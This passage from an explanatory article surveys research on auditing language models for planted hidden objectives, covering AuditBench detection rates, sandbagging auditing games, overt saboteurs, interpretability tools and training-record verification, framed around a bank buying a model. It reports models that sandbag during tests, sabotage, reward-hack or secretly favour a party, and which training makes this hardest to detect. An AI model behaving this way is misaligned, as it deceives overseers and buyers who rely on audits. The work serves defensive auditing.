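| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Adjustments to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

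The helper models mattered because the agent used its tools badly on its own. Without a helper, raw text and prefilling were no better than ordinary conversation, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text, the agent never tried it.

Some tools also misled the agent. Models that researchers had adjusted towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. With Petri's transcripts, the agent recognised a model that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it recognised an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

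These averages overstate a buyer's chances of catching a dishonest developer, who can choose how to train its model. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the agent succeeded with them 51.3% of the time, averaged over all the tools. The hardest had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. With those, the agent averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A stronger agent would probably do better on both.

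Sheshadri and colleagues also found that ordinary conversation works well for detecting behaviours that appear in nearly every answer, such as flattery, but often fails for behaviours that depend on the situation, including the preference for Russia. A developer working for a hidden sponsor would have good reason to prefer behaviours that depend on the situation.

### When access to the internals helps

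In AuditBench, the tools for studying a model's internals did worse than the best ways of questioning it, which seems to contradict the 2025 game. This may be partly because AuditBench's agents had no training data to search. The agents also struggled to interpret the tools' output. When one model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the output pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

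The tools did help in some cases. In one group of models, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Two of the questioning methods did slightly better than the second tool.

Goyal and colleagues argue that how much access an auditor needs depends on the question. When they tested four large language models for lies, access to a single internal layer brought most of the benefit, and deeper access sometimes made no difference or even hurt detection when the type of lie was unfamiliar.

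Access determined whether an auditor could detect a different trick, in which a developer passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small binary classifiers. The trick is a danger for an auditor who relies on the developer's API, but a buyer that has the model can avoid it by running the model on its own computers.

Comparing a model with others may make its internals easier to interpret. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that accounts for whatever a model shares with a panel of reference models, then examines what is left. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote an invented dessert brand. Features in the remainder were, on average, 5 to 22 times as active when the model pursued a planted objective as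 in comparable ordinary answers. Suppressing these features removed the planted behaviour completely.

However, the researchers had chosen objectives that were absent from the reference models, and they already knew which questions would reveal them. The bank in the example would know neither the objective nor which questions to ask. A slight preference for real funds would also probably be harder to notice than an invented dessert, because ordinary models discuss real funds too.

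### False alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the agent's success rates don't measure how often it would accuse a clean model. The agent would submit ten guesses about a clean model too, and even in a successful run most of its guesses may be wrong. A false accusation could lead a buyer to end a contract with an honest supplier.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute that included clean models. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which hid an ability during tests, and the other three were clean but had harmless quirks such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to sort them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three clean models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models,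 it got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models. The same training also improved some clean models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Anthropic had a much better result against models that made no attempt to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two clean ones. A human auditor correctly sorted all five within two hours, using about 2,100 conversations that an AI agent had generated. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, and it was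 lost when the agent averaged scores across thousands of them.

This supports keeping a person in the audit, but it is weak evidence about a supplier with something to hide, because the saboteurs sometimes wrote openly about their goal. Anthropic was also testing its own audit process, which it relies on when it tells the public that its models are safe.

Automated scores can also shift when the model under test hasn't changed. In Petri, one AI model invents a situation, a second is tested in it, and others score the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) changed the background material given to the first model. Adding a sample program lowered the average score for reward hacking from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10 in one pairing of models. Adding records from a related test raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1 in another pairing, and a summary of the test was enough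 to produce most of that increase. The effects on other behaviours were inconsistent.

A buyer comparing two suppliers' models should therefore use exactly the same audit set-up for both. The buyer also shouldn't let a supplier provide the auditor's background material, since an innocent-looking code sample might lower the score.

### Knowing whom to suspect

Lamerton and Roger studied models with a planted loyalty to a particular person. They tested only methods of questioning a model from outside, and none found the loyalty when the auditors knew merely that one might exist. Telling the auditors whom the model favoured helped a little, but even then no single technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

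An auditor could in principle test every possible beneficiary in every plausible situation. Lamerton and Roger used 20 automated conversations for each combination. At that rate, testing 30 possible beneficiaries in 50 situations would take 30,000 conversations (30 × 50 × 20), compared with 1,000 for one suspected beneficiary.

Ownership and payment records are therefore useful in examining a model, because they can suggest whom it might secretly favour. In the Oxygen Forensics case, US prosecutors allege that there was a concealed Russian owner. A buyer that discovered such an owner would know to test for favouritism towards Russia. The bank could start by testing for favouritism towards the investment companies that pay its supplier. Even a test for favouritism towards the right party could miss the loyalty.

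### What a clean result is worth

Unlike a buyer, the auditors in nearly all of these experiments knew that at least some of the models had something to find, so they had a reason to keep looking. Cooperative researchers had planted the objectives and could confirm the right answer. AuditBench adds that its narrow, deliberate training may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually. A buyer may have one advantage, however, since a real saboteur might be less skilled than the researchers.

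An audit that finds nothing should therefore reassure a buyer only slightly. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a planted objective, an invented figure. If the audit detects such objectives 22% of the time and never accuses a clean model, the chance after a clean result is

(0.05 × 0.78) / (0.05 × 0.78 + 0.95) ≈ 3.9%.

It would still be about 2.2% with a detection rate of 58%, AuditBench's best average. Theoretical work in cryptography has also shown that, under standard assumptions, no feasible amount of testing could reveal some planted behaviours.

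### Records of how the model was made

A buyer can learn more by checking how the developer made the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a signed training record could contain: the versions of the data and code, the software and hardware, the settings, the start and end times, and a digest of the finished model, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's file. In practice any change to the file changes the digest, so the buyer can use it to confirm that the record refers to the model it received.

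The record is still the developer's own account. A valid signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest developer can sign a false claim. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes this problem for quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. A third party often does the compression, and if it adds something harmful, it can still validly sign the result.

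The paper proposes that whoever compresses the model sign a list of everything that went into the process, so that others can repeat it and compare the results. The researchers repeated an earlier step in preparing one published model, starting from the original developer's files, and reproduced the published file exactly.

Training is much more expensive to repeat than compression. *ExclaveFL* (2024) notes that people usually have to accept claims about training based on the developer's reputation, and that nobody can verify such claims for a model available only through an API. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that even if an auditor reads the declared data, the developer may have trained on other data. The bank's supplier could hand over 6,000 harmless conversations and leave out the 300 that praised the funds.

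Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose ways to check that the declared data produced the model. They use the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen. Each copy of the model saved during training should show this effect for the examples that the training record lists at that point. The developer also commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so that it can't adjust those choices later. These methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, though a new kind of cheating might still get through.

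*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a method in which the checker repeats only parts of the training. The checker trains some of the saved copies on the data that the record says came next, and compares each result with the next saved copy. A large difference means the account is false. The checker also needs to check the starting model, because a developer could train secretly on other data before the recorded training begins. When the supplier has fine-tuned a public model, the bank can compare the starting model's digest with the public model's.

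Developers may be reluctant to hand over saved copies because these reveal their methods. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes mathematical proofs that tie a fine-tuned model to its declared data without revealing everything about the training. But such proofs are of little use if nobody can trust the developer's account of the data.

### Reading the data and repeating the training

A buyer that knows which data the developer used still has to find anything harmful in it. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate how concerning each conversation was in samples of 100, drawn from data they had deliberately contaminated. When about 12% of the conversations were harmful, the model gave its highest rating to 7, of which 5 were harmful. When about 3% were harmful, it gave that rating to 3, of which 1 was harmful.

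These counts are very small, and the screen probably missed many of the harmful conversations. But one clear example is enough reason for the buyer to investigate. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could prepare data that looks harmless to such a screen.

Independent retraining applies the idea of the Gujarat back-checks to a model. The bank would give the declared data and the original public model to a second firm and ask it to repeat the fine-tuning. If the first supplier had used 300 undeclared conversations, they would not affect the second firm's model. The bank could use that model without discovering what was wrong with the first, much as the sandbagging researchers could restore a model's performance without knowing whether it had been hiding anything.

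It could also compare the two models' answers to questions about funds. Small differences would prove little, because two honest training runs rarely produce identical models unless they use the same seed and equipment. A consistent preference in only one model would be good evidence that the declared account was incomplete.

This is practical for fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations, but rarely for a large model trained from scratch. It also fails if the harmful examples are in the declared data or if the public model already had the objective, because the second firm would reproduce the problem. The bank would have to screen the data first, and it would still have to trust whoever made the public model.

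Outside evaluators seldom have the access that these checks require. Brundage and colleagues report that such evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data or see a model's internals. A buyer that commissions a model is in a stronger position because it can refuse to sign a contract that doesn't grant this access. The contract should require the supplier to deliver the data, code, settings and saved copies of the model along with the final version. The buyer should ask for these before work begins, since a supplier can't produce copies it never saved.

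Confirming a hidden objective doesn't show who put it there or why. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that a list of a product's components also omits who or what introduced a change and whether a person reviewed it. If the bank found 40 conversations praising one company's funds, it would need a record of which account added them, when, and from what source. They might have come from a brochure that a careless employee copied into the data, but if the employee wrote them the week after a payment from the investment company, that would be strong evidence of a concealed purpose.
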